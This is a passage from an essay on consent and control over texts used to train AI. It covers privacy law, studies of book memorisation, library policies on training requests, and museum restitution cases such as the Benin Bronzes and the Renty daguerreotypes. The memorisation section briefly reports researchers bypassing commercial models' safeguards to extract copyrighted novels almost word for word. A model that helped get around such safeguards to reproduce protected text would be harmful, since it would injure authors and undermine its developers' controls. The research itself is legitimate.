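A company that processes such information needs a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, the company must have a lawful purpose and need the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI training, to be judged case by case. It told regulators to consider, among other things, whether people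 could reasonably have expected the use given where and how they had shared the information, which is close to Nissenbaum's test.

In mid-2024 Meta paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after regulators and campaigners objected. In the same weeks Brazil's data protection authority ordered it to stop training on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) if it did not comply, ABC News reported. The authority lifted the ban that August, after Meta agreed to notify users and give them a simple way to object. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to block the European plan, and Meta went ahead in Europe too, with notices and an objection form.

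Brazil's statute is unusually explicit that anyone who uses public information must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making it public. Even so, regulators in Brazil, like those in Europe, treated training as a new use that people should be told about and may refuse, but not one that needs their prior consent. The United States has no national privacy law that would require even notice and a right to refuse.

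An opt-out is practical when a company trains on its own users' data, as Meta does, because it can notify them all. A developer that downloads an archived crawl has no contact details for the woman with epilepsy, and she has no reason to write to a company she has never heard of. The GDPR gives health information extra protection, with an exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public" about herself. A developer would surely rely on that exception for a post on an open forum, but it would not cover the sister, who published nothing. On a strict reading, the sister has the better legal claim, though she may not know the post exists.

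### How much of a text a model keeps

Developers often say that a model stores only statistical patterns, not the data it was trained on. If that were true, training would look more like reading than copying. Whether a model stores its training data also matters for privacy law, because European regulators would treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data was insignificant.

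Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test on books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books from a pirated collection that several developers had trained on. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They repeated this to the end of the book, starting ten characters later each time.

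They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in a thousand. This is a demanding test because the model has to get fifty tokens in a row right. A model that gave each correct token a 90 percent probability would get all fifty right only about once in two hundred tries. To reach one in a thousand, it has to give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average, which hardly any model does for ordinary prose it has not memorised.

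Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. Given a few words from the opening of *Harry Potter*, it could write out a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

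Companies put safeguards around their commercial models to prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025, measuring how much of a book each would reproduce nearly word for word. These were their best results for the same Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the novel reproduced |
|---|---|
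| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two. The novel was also an extreme case. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers further trained three commercial models on one author's work, and the models began to reproduce passages from books by unrelated authors. The models' safeguards had evidently hidden the text without removing it. Of the 81 books tested, 80 appear in known pirate collections, while about 61 percent of the recovered passages are missing from two very large corpora made from Common Crawl. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on whole books, not just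 extracts posted online.

So the claim that models keep nothing of their training texts is not always true, though it may be true of most texts. In a case about OpenAI, a German court ruled that text memorised inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal in early 2026.

These results don't transfer neatly to the formulas or the post. Famous novels probably occur in training data many times, in whole copies, extracts and quotations. A deleted forum post might occur once, or twice if a crawler visited the page more than once. To repeat the fifty-token test on it, someone would need the preceding fifty tokens, and a person who has those probably has the rest. The chance that a stranger could get a model to reproduce her post is very likely small.

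The tests also measure the wrong thing in her case. They count long runs of exact wording, which matter to a novelist, but her secret would fit into a dozen words in any order. A model could show no memorisation on any of these tests and still connect her job and her town with a seizure at work. Measuring whether models make that kind of connection from posts like hers would be more useful than another test on Harry Potter.

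### Does a model learn the way a reader does?

The view that training is just reading rests mainly on a comparison with human learning. In Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026), Dave Hansen notes that scholars absorb facts and ideas from everything they read and pass them on later, and nobody expects them to trace each one to its source. He asks librarians to imagine telling a reader that, if the library ever disapproves of her use of a book, she must stop and promise to forget what she learned from it. No library would say that to a person, so he doubts that it should say it to a developer.

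A person may remember a typical page better than a model does. A careful reader of the epilepsy post, for example, would remember it better than a model trained on it once among trillions of words. The only reader known to have caused the woman trouble was the colleague who recognised her.

Few readers could recite a 304-page novel from its opening words, however, and people differ from models in other ways too. What a person learns from reading stays with that person, while a company can serve a model to millions of people at once. Forum members also answer to the forum, and they know the moderators can remove them for gossiping about another member's illness.

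Scale also matters on its own. People who walk down a street accept that passers-by will see them. But if a city filmed every street and kept the footage, most would think this was something new and want a say in it, even though the cameras recorded only what a passer-by could have seen. Open Future's *Publishing cultural heritage data in the age of AI* describes the same change for libraries and museums, which designed their access rules for people consulting single works and now face demand for whole collections at once.

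The comparison does show that learning from a text is no wrong in itself. It does not show that the writer agreed to it.

### The libraries' statement

By 2026, AI companies had begun offering to pay for digitising rare collections in return for the right to train on them. In January, Leo Lo, who runs the University of Virginia's libraries, published rules for such requests in *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026). He sums them up as "No access without control". In March, he and a group of American research libraries turned the principles into a shared text, the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026).

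Its central claim is that training a general model is "a disposition decision, not an access decision". Archivists use "disposition" for what finally happens to a record, such as transfer or destruction. When a library grants someone access to a letter, the person reads it and the letter goes back in its box. The signatories argue that when a company trains on the letter, the content permanently enters the model's weights, cut off from its source, and the library can no longer govern how anyone uses it.

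The signatories agree to sort each request into one of four classes: retrieval, fine-tuning, general training or evaluation. They will treat payment for digitising and the right to train as separate agreements. They will ask whether the system's answers lead back to the sources and whether the library can have its material removed. They favour retrieval, and each library refuses broad commercial training without those safeguards by default, though it can make exceptions. They also share a confidential record of the kinds of requests they receive, leaving out prices.

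University of Virginia Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice* lists twelve founding signatories, all U.S. university libraries. By November, more than twenty libraries and archives had joined, including the National University of Singapore, Lo told a Chinese news site in *“AI答案经济”来临，图书馆如何守住知识的可信度？* (赵, 2026). Lo also raised a concern about consent. Indigenous communities entrusted some of Virginia's collections to the library. If one of them later asked the library to stop making its material public, and a company had already trained on it, the library might be unable to honor the request.

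Hansen published his criticism of Lo's protocol on 16 March, before the commitments took effect on 3 April. He accepts that some records need restrictions, including some that could endanger living people, but he objects that the protocol bases restrictions on the user's technology rather than on how sensitive the material is. The protocol requires AI systems to trace their answers back through training to particular documents. No current method can do this reliably, so in his view the requirement amounts to a ban. He also warns that small research groups, unlike companies with legal departments, can't cope with contracts and conditions. He adds that libraries have spent years telling publishers not to restrict AI research in this way.

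The signatories reply that donors gave these papers on particular terms and could not have foreseen training, so a library has a duty to check a new use against those terms. Their statement also softens Lo's protocol into a presumption that each library may set aside. That is not a ban, so Hansen's charge fits the protocol better than the statement. His point about sensitivity still holds, because the presumption covers seed catalogues as well as oral histories.

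Thomas Padilla, a librarian at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, takes a middle position that seems better than either. In *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (2026), an online discussion among librarians, he finds Hansen more persuasive overall but would keep exceptions for material that carries responsibilities to a community, such as Indigenous data and oral histories. In the same discussion, Ingrid Mason described a card catalogue full of sensitive First Nations information that the National Museum of Australia was about to digitise, and thought it fairly safe to say that no tech company would ever get the data. In *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026), the Association of Research Libraries also holds both views. It repeats the position of American library groups that training is fair use, and insists that libraries owe particular duties to the communities their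 collections came from.

Padilla's rule works only if a library knows what is in its collections, and many institutions have never fully described theirs. Since nobody can reverse the training, a presumption against it makes sense for collections that no one has checked, but it is harder to defend once someone has checked them.

The statement doesn't cover forums, earlier agreements, or widely held published books such as Mooney's 1891 volume. It isn't legally binding, and it expires on 3 April 2027 unless the signatories renew it.

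The case of Oxford's Bodleian Library shows why the signatories want to keep digitising separate from training. In March 2025, the university announced a partnership in which OpenAI would digitise some of the library's texts. The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026), citing internal documents seen by The Guardian, reports that the digitised material went into OpenAI's training set. Three days later, Bodleian Libraries (2026) issued an AI policy promising always to put the integrity and provenance of its collections first.

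Some donors now decide this themselves. In *The Cost of Open by Default in the AI Era*, Rosalyn Metz, a library technologist, describes a recent contract for an author's papers. It forbids anyone to train generative AI on the papers or to build a chatbot that imitates the author, but lets the library use AI to transcribe and catalogue them. The donor clearly regards training as a use that needs its own consent, and has refused to give it. Metz could think of only two ways to honour the contract fully. The library could keep the papers off the public internet, or it could make every reader sign a legal agreement before opening them.

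## Does a claim to an object extend to its copies?

Museums have long debated whether to return objects taken under pressure. Restitution claims, which seek the return of an object or of authority over it to those who lost it, usually concern something that only one holder can have. If the Smithsonian gave Swimmer's notebook to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, the Smithsonian would no longer have it. But the text that Mooney printed in 1891 would still be on Project Gutenberg and probably in many models. The museum debate is therefore useful for thinking about AI only to the extent that what people do with copies can also bring the benefits of a return.

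### Museums for every nation

In December 2002 a group of museum directors published the *Declaration on the Importance and Value of Universal Museums*. Bailey (2003), in *We serve all cultures, say the big, global museums*, lists nineteen initial signatories, including the heads of the British Museum, the Louvre and the Metropolitan Museum. Neil MacGregor of the British Museum admitted to Bailey that the museum's dispute with Greece over the Parthenon sculptures had prompted the declaration.

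The directors argued that museums acquired their older objects under conditions unlike today's, and that people should judge those acquisitions by the values of the time. They said the objects had since become part of the museums that cared for them. The world admires Greek sculpture, they wrote, partly because the public could see it beside the work of other civilisations. They accepted that each claim needs its own judgment, but said that museums serve "the people of every nation". Ronald de Leeuw of the Rijksmuseum told Bailey that these arguments did not apply to recent acquisitions such as illegally exported antiquities.

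Geoffrey Lewis, who chaired the ethics committee of the International Council of Museums, wrote in 2004 that the declaration's real purpose was greater immunity from claims, according to the archaeology blog Looting Matters (2010). In January 2020, even the director of London's Victoria and Albert Museum questioned the declaration on BBC radio, according to the Museums Association (2020).

The museum directors' main argument, that their collections serve the people of every nation, works better for copies than for originals. People have to travel to London to see the British Museum's Parthenon sculptures, but anyone online can look at a scan, and Athens loses nothing when they do. Supporters of open training can claim to serve everyone without keeping anything from anyone. A museum has a harder time making that claim, because a good scan weakens its reason for keeping the original.

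The appeal to the values of the time is less useful to them. Mooney's purchases would fit the declaration's list of how museums got things ("purchase, gift, or partage", the last being a division of excavated finds), which omits looting. But Swimmer set conditions, Wilnoti refused for a winter, and other healers protested. These Cherokees objected by their own standards in the 1880s, so the values of the time did not all support Mooney. And under de Leeuw's exception for recent acquisitions, this argument would not defend collecting forum posts from 2021.

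### The report to President Macron

In November 2017 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in Burkina Faso that he wanted the conditions for returning African heritage to Africa, temporarily or permanently, to be in place within five years. He asked the economist Felwine Sarr and the art historian Bénédicte Savoy how to do it, and they delivered *The Restitution of African Cultural Heritage* a year later, according to Cultural Property News' *Savoy-Sarr Report on African Art Restitution*. They argued that colonial wars had brought money to the art market and prestige to museums. They recommended that France change its law, which barred museums from giving up public collections, and make agreements with African states that asked for objects back.

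Both sides were arguing about who should hold a single object. The directors favoured the museum, where visitors could compare it with other cultures' work, while Sarr and Savoy favoured the society that had lost it. Returning the object settles that question and usually restores possession, authority, acknowledgement and income together. When there are copies, one party can have some of these without the others.

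| What a return restores | An object | A digital copy | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The community has it and the museum doesn't | The community can have a perfect copy, but so can everyone else | Nothing separate exists to hand over |
| Authority | The community decides who may see it | The community can control the files a museum holds, if the museum agrees, but not copies elsewhere | The community can set terms for the next model, if the developer agrees |
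| Acknowledgement | The new holder writes the label | A corrected credit can travel with the file | The model can learn a corrected account if its corpus contains one |
| Income | Visitors and loans | Licence fees, where anyone still has the right to charge | A payment, by agreement or by law |

Handing over a copy can still be a return when a people has lost the content as well as the object, as the Passamaquoddy had lost songs recorded on the wax cylinders. Many Cherokee families who sold manuscripts to Mooney kept no copy, so scans would give their descendants text they don't have.

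French law gives authors moral rights that never expire, so their heirs can demand credit or object to distribution long after the copyright has ended. Mali, Chad, Cameroon and Madagascar have similar rules. These rights depend on an identifiable author whose work once had copyright, but colonial collectors often didn't record who had carved a mask or sung a song.

### Scan first, return later

In a short passage on digital material, Sarr and Savoy wanted France to digitise its remaining documents about Africa, including Ethiopian manuscripts in the national library, and put everything on one open portal. They called for "a radical practice of sharing", with free access and free use as the goal. IFLA, the international library federation, reads them as asking museums to digitise returned collections first and open the files to everyone, and calls the recommendation easy to miss.

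Pavis and Wallace (2019), two law lecturers at the University of Exeter, argued in *Response to the 2018 Sarr-Savoy Report* that France would be giving back the objects while keeping control of how the world sees them. They wrote that the countries and communities that get the objects back should decide whether to make copies at all, and that no return should depend on that decision. In all, 108 scholars and practitioners supported the response.

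They also pointed to a double standard, because African countries would have had to accept an openness that most French museums avoided. French institutions claimed rights in their own scans as far as the law allowed, and Pavis and Wallace could name only thirteen that had opened some or all of their collections for any use. Their other objection resembles Christen's point about norms. They argued that intellectual property is a Western idea, and that the public domain is therefore Western too, since it is whatever intellectual property leaves over.

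One of their examples, which could have come from Mooney's book, is a community that let a researcher record a secret ritual for a particular study but refused any wider release. Publishing the recording on an open portal would override that refusal, no matter who owned the rights to it.

Sarr and Savoy's proposal does have advantages. Most people in Dakar or Bamako can't visit archives in Paris, and a free portal would save them both the fare and image fees. Scans would also preserve a record of objects lost to fire or theft. Pavis and Wallace accept that communities may turn out to want open access, and note that the philosopher Achille Mbembe has described African societies with their own open systems for sharing knowledge, but they object to France making the decision. They suggest that France pay for digitisation where communities want it, and that each inventory include the question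 of whether copying is appropriate, even for preservation.

They are right about the order of events. Someone who posted photographs of a stolen diary's pages online and then returned the diary would not have put matters right. Photographing a stolen painting before returning it would harm the owner much less. Sarr and Savoy's passage covers both kinds of material, and a single rule does not suit both well.

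### Digital Benin

In 1897, British soldiers looted the royal palace of Benin, in what is now Nigeria, and its brass plaques, heads and ivories ended up in museums around the world. Digital Benin is an online catalogue of 5,304 of these objects, held by 139 institutions in 21 countries. A German foundation gave 1.5 million euros for the catalogue. The project's press kit describes offices in Hamburg and Benin City, a team of fourteen, and advisers in Nigeria, Kenya and the United States.

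The team gathered each museum's records and pictures, then added information those records usually lack. Visitors can look up objects by their names in Edo, the language of Benin, and hear how people made and used them. They can also listen to oral histories recorded in and around Benin City, trace the dealers and officers who handled each piece, and see on a map where it is now.

The catalogue restores a good deal of acknowledgement and some authority, because people from Benin City help decide how it describes the objects. It does not return any bronzes. It can help claimants, who must know which museum has a plaque before they can ask for its return, but a museum could also cite it as a reason to do nothing more. There is a separate dispute over who should own the bronzes once a museum gives them up.

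The catalogue matters for AI because of the added text. Tidy, Smith and colleagues warn that museum records of colonial objects often contain nothing from the objects' makers (*Coloniality, Collections and the Responsible Use of AI in Museums and Heritage*, a toolkit by British universities and the Royal Armouries). A model trained on those records would learn the museums' descriptions. A model also trained on Digital Benin might give a plaque its Edo name, but nobody has published a test of this.

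### The photographs of Renty and Delia

In 1850 Louis Agassiz, a Harvard zoologist, toured plantations in South Carolina looking for people he considered racially "pure" Africans. He wanted support for polygenism, the theory that the races had separate origins. Joseph Zealy, a photographer in Columbia, made daguerreotypes of several enslaved people for him. Renty Taylor had to undress, and his daughter Delia had to pose naked to the waist. A daguerreotype is an early type of photograph that has no negative, so each image is unique.

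In 1976, a researcher found the plates in an attic at Harvard's Peabody Museum and worried about the families of the people pictured on them. Harvard claimed the plates as its property.

Tamara Lanier's mother had told her about an ancestor, Papa Renty, who taught himself to read and held secret Bible readings. In 2011 Lanier wrote to Harvard with evidence of her descent and asked how it used the pictures. The university's president replied that museum staff would pass on anything new. According to Lanier, they never did. In 2017 Harvard put Renty's picture on a book cover and on a conference programme, whose caption said he had "returned to invisibility". She sued in 2019.

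In 2022 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Tamara Lanier's claim to own the plates, partly because she had sued too late (FindLaw, *Tamara Lanier v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*). The judges also held that a photograph belongs to whoever made or commissioned it, even when the sitter had no choice. But they let her sue for emotional distress. They had to take her account of the facts as true at that stage, and they reasoned that because Harvard had a part in the coercion, it owed her a careful answer once she came forward with documents.

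While looking for a precedent, the judges considered a Massachusetts law against photographing people naked without their knowledge and consent. It punishes anyone who takes such a picture or passes it on, but does not make the victim the owner. So a law can restrict copies without deciding who owns the original. A source community would need a rule of that sort, since it seldom owns the tape or the manuscript.

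But the court also held that the First Amendment protected Harvard's use of the pictures to comment on slavery, a matter of public concern, however badly Harvard had described its own role. A developer with a scraped copy would be in a stronger position than Harvard, because it had no part in what Agassiz did. If a descendant wrote to the developer, the developer would have the notice that triggered Harvard's duty, but it would not share the history behind that duty.

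Harvard settled in May 2025 and agreed to give the plates to a museum in South Carolina, WBUR (2025) reported. The university still said it could not confirm Lanier's descent. The International African American Museum's *From Pseudoscience to Homecoming* (2026) says its own genealogists helped link her to Renty and Delia, and that fifteen plates, showing seven people, arrived in late 2025. The deal set no legal precedent, and some terms are undisclosed, according to Cultural Property News' *Lanier v. Harvard Settles*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the deal covers Harvard's scans or any licences Harvard had sold. Lanier's lawyer says Harvard made money from licensing the images.

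### The copies that stay in circulation

WBUR's *Early photos of enslaved people in 1850 head home from Harvard* (2026) reports that the Charleston museum plans to preserve the plates and display photographs made from them. The museum will tell the story through copies, as Harvard did, but it will now write the account, and it has promised to put the seven people's lives ahead of Agassiz's project.

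When an object changes hands, copies elsewhere stay where they were. Harvard's 2017 book is still on people's shelves, and copyright in a picture from 1850 expired long ago. Some captions do change. *Fassena, profile*, a page on the photography history site Luminous-Lint, now names the Charleston museum as the holder of one of the plates and describes the lawsuit. No one could have forced the site to do so, and a dataset that copied the picture earlier would still have the old caption, or none.

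The art historian Temi Odumosu took up the same problem in *The Crying Child* (2020), about colonial photographs that institutions put online under open licences. The title refers to a picture of a child in tears, and Odumosu calls for an ethics of care in the digital commons. An open licence gives permission under copyright, but it doesn't establish whether the child or the child's family would want the picture on a poster, in an advertisement or in an image generator's training data. The child could not have agreed to any of these uses, even if a parent was present when the picture was taken.

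### Museum collections as training data

For years museums heard that opening their collections was a public duty, and AI companies are now among the largest users of the collections they opened. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, uses the phrase "paradox of open" to describe how free resources also benefit companies that give nothing back. In a talk summarised in CultureHive's *Changes and Challenges in Heritage and Open Knowledge*, he said the problem is more complicated for the collections of marginalised or Indigenous communities. E. M. Lewis-Jong of the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities offer datasets on their own terms, makes a similar complaint in an essay that McCook quotes.

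In December 2025 Open Future proposed a framework for museums, libraries and archives that must decide whether to make their collections available for training. It keeps access open wherever possible and describes when conditions may be justified, with different terms for different kinds of access. Creative Commons, whose licences most open collections use, is developing a set of tools, CC Signals. Its *The Prodigious Value of Sharing Heritage* presents them as a path between a "free for all" and "defensive enclosure". The Creative Commons (2026) guide to opening collections also covers cultural rights and interests before the choice of how to open a collection.

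These proposals are worthwhile because they help a museum bargain with a developer, but they mostly treat the museum as the party with something to protect. Pavis and Wallace's objection applies here too. If Harvard had attached a signal to Renty's picture in 2017, the signal would have recorded Harvard's wishes and not Lanier's. The tools would do more for source communities if museums had to ask them what to put in the signal, at least for objects with a contested history.

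Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, cites an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets, which found the wrong licence category in over half of cases and missing attribution in more than 70 percent. Noh blames developers for pursuing large datasets without investing in rules to govern them. Whatever the cause, a museum that corrects a caption can't assume that the correction will reach the datasets.

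Tidy and colleagues go further than the other proposals by insisting that deciding not to use AI must remain a real option. They wrote mainly for museums that want to use AI, after a 2024 workshop with fifty museum and heritage staff, but a museum could also treat refusing to supply data as a real option.

### Which wrongs a copy repeats

A claim to an object extends to its copies when the original wrong was exposing something. Agassiz wronged Renty and Delia by having them stripped and photographed, and showing the pictures to others repeats part of that wrong. Mooney promised to keep the words of the formulas secret, so each new copy goes against that promise. When the wrong was taking something away, a copy repeats much less of it. A photograph of a Benin plaque takes nothing more from Benin City, and the people there who worked on the catalogue chose to publish it. But some of the looted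 objects came from royal altars, and the palace might want to hold back certain images.

By this test, the claim over the epilepsy post is even stronger than the one over the daguerreotypes, because all of the post's harm comes from exposure. The Cherokee case involves two claims. The Eastern Band could ask for Swimmer's notebook as a museum object, on the usual grounds for restitution, and could separately ask developers to respect his conditions for the text, but winning the first claim would not help with the second.

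Removing a text from training data gives the claimant less than returning a museum object does. When a Berlin museum returns a bronze, people in Benin City gain the object that visitors to Berlin lose. When a developer drops a text from its corpus, the community gains no object or income, and the text remains available elsewhere. Asking permission, paying and giving credit restore more, and a developer can do all three without recalling any model weights. A bronze also needs to be returned only once, whereas control over copies requires continued monitoring.

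Lanier's case shows that claimants may not want the material to disappear. She wanted the pictures in a museum where people would learn who her ancestor Renty was. The court called the daguerreotypes "damning proof of the evils of American slavery", and a corpus without any account of them would contain less information about both Agassiz and Renty. A model trained on reports of her lawsuit would probably learn that Renty taught others to read, which a model trained only on Harvard's caption could not.

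Researchers could check how often acknowledgement carries over to copies. They could find online copies of the fifteen plates, record how many now name the sitters and the new holder, and ask models trained before and after the settlement who Renty was. Digital Benin would allow a similar test with Edo names. If corrections spread well, museums and communities could get much of what they want by publishing better accounts. Otherwise, the case for controlling the copies themselves would be stronger.

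Part of this question is for negotiators to settle, because no experiment can show who ought to decide about a scan. Governments returning objects could state in each agreement who controls the existing copies, whether the museum must delete its own, and whether anyone may train AI models on them. Several agreements with different terms would show what communities ask for when they can choose. Neither the directors in 2002 nor Sarr and Savoy, in their passage on sharing, left communities that choice.

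## Who can consent for the dead and for a community?

A community can decide what happens to copies only if someone can speak for it. Swimmer, who set conditions on the Cherokee formulas, died in 1899, eight years after the government printed them. His descendants, the Eastern Band's government, and a healer who still uses such texts might all want to speak for him, and they could easily disagree.

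### What the dead can still lose

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and when it comes we no longer exist. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can harm the dead, since a harm needs a living victim. By this argument, Mooney may have wronged Swimmer in 1891, when Swimmer was alive, but a developer who trains a model on the formulas in 2026 does nothing to him.

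The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that harm is a setback to someone's interests, whether or not the person feels it. A man whose colleagues spread lies about him is worse off even if he never finds out. If people can be harmed without feeling it, death does not obviously protect them from harm, because some of their interests, such as keeping a good name or having a promise to them kept, can still be advanced or set back after they die.

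It still seems odd that an act in 2026 could harm a man who lived in 1887. George Pitcher, writing in the same year as Feinberg, replied that the later event makes something true of the earlier person without causing anything in the past. If the world blew up during the next presidency, he pointed out, today's president would already be the second-to-last, though nobody could know it. On this view, Swimmer in 1887 was already a man whose conditions others would break. Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that this view is mistaken, and that the duties people feel towards the dead rest on other grounds, such as the claims of heirs.

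If interests do outlive people, anyone using a century-old record should ask what its subject wanted and whether that can still be thwarted. Swimmer's interest in his fees ended when he died, but his interest in keeping the formulas from people who had not earned them may have survived him. He also wanted strangers to know how much the Cherokees had known, and the asylum patient who complained of beatings presumably wanted someone to believe her. So the theory supports publication as readily as secrecy, and it gives no guidance on the thousands of people in a parish register whose wishes nobody recorded.

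If the dead can't be harmed, their own claims end at death, and any reason for restraint must come from the living. Descendants may mind, and patients may tell their doctors less if they expect their files to become public when they die. On this view, the age of a record matters less than who cares about it now. The case for restraint is stronger for a formula from the 1880s that Cherokee healers still guard than for a 1990 diary whose author left no family or friends.

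Legislators have mostly settled for protecting dead people's information for a fixed number of years. The EU's data protection law does not cover the dead, and Canada's Privacy Act protects personal information for only 20 years after death, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017). A fixed term is reasonable for a medical file but works badly for a religious secret, because a healer hands the secret to a successor and the reason for guarding it does not expire.

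Both arguments are reasons to consult living people, Feinberg's because they can report what the dead wanted and Callahan's because their own interests count. Those interests can conflict with what the dead wanted, since a grandson may know that his grandfather wanted silence and still want to publish.

### Songs that the tribal council did not own

In the 1980s, Library of Congress staff took copies of old wax cylinder recordings to Native American communities and had to decide who should receive them. Judith Gray, who joined this programme, the Federal Cylinder Project, in 1983, describes their routine in the National Recording Preservation Foundation's podcast *Native American Sound Recordings, Communities, and the Federal Cylinder Project*. Native advisers told the staff that a federal agency could not bypass a tribe's government, so they wrote to the tribal chair and informed the state's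 members of Congress before looking for the families or ritual specialists whose songs they had.

They needed that last step because a local government is not necessarily the right recipient for something that belongs to a religious society or a family, as the staff's own account in Cultural Survival's *Returning Music to the Makers* explains. One collection might hold both lullabies and songs from medicine bundles, which are sets of sacred objects whose owners would not want outsiders to hear the songs. Staff sometimes visited a reservation's smaller, more traditional settlements so that people outside the tribal offices would know what was coming back.

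The singer could also be the wrong person to ask. The anthropologist Paul Radin wanted songs belonging to traditional societies whose members refused to record them, so he approached people who had converted to the peyote religion. Francis La Flesche brought singers from Oklahoma to Washington to get them away from neighbours who objected. All these singers agreed to sing, and a signed consent form from any of them would have satisfied most university ethics boards, but it would still have left out the people who owned the songs. Gray remembers one group of descendants who were embarrassed by their ancestor's recordings and wondered whether the singer had given away something that should have stayed in the community.

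Some of the returned cassettes sat untouched on a shelf or vanished, in some cases because staff had not reached the people who cared most. The Omaha return went better. The tribal council and the tribal historian worked with the Library on an album, and elders gave copies to high school graduates. Members of the Hethu'shka Society, a group of honoured veterans, travelled to Washington and performed some of its old songs.

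The Eastern Band's government is the right body to ask first about using Mooney's formulas. Others may also need to be asked, because Mooney got the texts from particular healers and families. The Algonquian dictionary project deals with this by giving each language group its own editors.

### The Oba and the museum commission

In Nigeria, both the king of Benin and a federal agency had good claims to the Benin Bronzes. The king, Oba Ewuare II, is the great-great-grandson of the ruler whose palace British soldiers looted in 1897. The agency, the National Commission for Museums and Monuments, is responsible for the country's heritage. According to the director of Cambridge's Museum of Archaeology and Anthropology, European museums can generally return objects only to government agencies (Harris, 2026, *Cambridge University to return 100 Benin Bronzes to Nigeria*). The governor of Edo State,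 where Benin City is, instead backed a plan for a new museum in the city.

In March 2023 outgoing President Muhammadu Buhari declared that the Oba owned the returned bronzes. The commission said it had been "blindsided" (New Lines Magazine, *Nigeria Debates the Fate of Returning Benin Bronzes*), and Cambridge paused its plan to give up 116 pieces. Early in 2025 the two sides agreed that the commission would manage the bronzes on the Oba's behalf for five years, since the palace lacked the facilities (Africanews, *Nigeria's museum to oversee return of Benin Bronzes*, 2025). A year later Cambridge transferred legal ownership to the commission under that arrangement, keeping seventeen pieces on loan (University of Cambridge, *Cambridge University returns legal ownership of 116 Benin artefacts*).

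Museums still choose different recipients. *Toward a New Relational Ethics* reports that the Smithsonian gave 29 bronzes to the commission in 2022, and that Boston's Museum of Fine Arts gave two to the Oba in 2025. In October 2026 a Dutch museum director handed a plaque to the Oba in person (Artdaily, *Dutch museum returns Benin bronze plaque to royal palace*, 2026). Protesters had forced the new museum in Benin City to call off its opening in November 2025, even though its director had said since 2021 that it was not meant to house the bronzes. In November 2026 the Oba was still complaining of people who had tried to "re-loot" them, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

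Germany's foreign office told New Lines that Nigerians would decide who received the bronzes and that Germany attached no conditions. That position is respectful, but Cambridge could not act on it while Nigerians disagreed about who should receive them, so it waited almost three years. Waiting did little damage because the bronzes stayed safe and either claimant could still receive them. But if a developer trains on Cherokee texts before working out which of three Cherokee governments to ask, that government has lost the chance to decide whether the texts are used.

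The compromise is also a useful model because it separates the right to decide from the work of looking after things. A small nation could keep authority over its recordings while a university runs the server.

### Testimony that nobody claims

From the 1860s to the 1990s, Canada required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend residential schools, which churches ran and the government paid for. Staff abused thousands of them. A settlement in 2006 created a compensation scheme, the Independent Assessment Process, and more than 38,000 survivors applied. They had to name their abusers and describe in detail what had happened, and officials promised them confidentiality.

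The federal government and the national truth commission wanted the records archived. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them in 2017, agreeing with a lower court that the settlement had put survivors "in control of their own stories". It upheld an order to keep the records for 15 years and then destroy them, unless the survivor asks to save them. The judges admitted that this might go against the wishes of claimants who had died without being given the choice. They called that a "lesser injustice" than disclosing records that most claimants had expected nobody else to see.

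The records are due to be destroyed on 19 September 2027, and McLeod (2026) reported in *‘Almost too much to contemplate’* that the order still stood in October 2026. Until then, a survivor can take a copy, or deposit the records at the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation with or without personal details, and can withdraw them later. The Centre warns that withdrawal cannot recall details that have already become public. Before any deposit, officials black out anything that identifies other people, a protection the epilepsy patient's sister lacks.

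So far 109 survivors have saved their records, about three in every thousand. *Feds launch new IAP notice program* (Walker, 2026) describes how survivors were supposed to learn that they could do this. Experts had recommended meetings in the communities, but the judge in charge left these out to protect confidentiality. Officials ran a media campaign for about four months in 2019, sent packages to communities and set up a website. They mailed letters only to 34 claimants living abroad. A new federal campaign, announced in November 2026, again includes no direct contact.

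People disagree about what the silence means. Kathleen Keating, who presided over more than 500 hearings, told Windspeaker (*Survivors can choose keep or destroy residential school adjudication records*) that everyone who spoke to her would want the records destroyed. Some had vomited at the thought that their story might reach their community or even their family. Cyca (2026) reports in *Canada plans to destroy thousands of residential school testimonies* that Connie Walker, a journalist from the Okanese First Nation, and the lawyer Kimberly Murray think many survivors don't know about the deadline. They argue that the testimonies contain evidence about abusers and unmarked graves.

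Keating's evidence is good for the time of the hearings, but she concedes that some people may have changed their minds since. The figure of 109 is poor evidence for any conclusion, because nobody knows how many survivors made a choice. In practice, the court chose for almost all of them when it decided how to treat those who did not respond.

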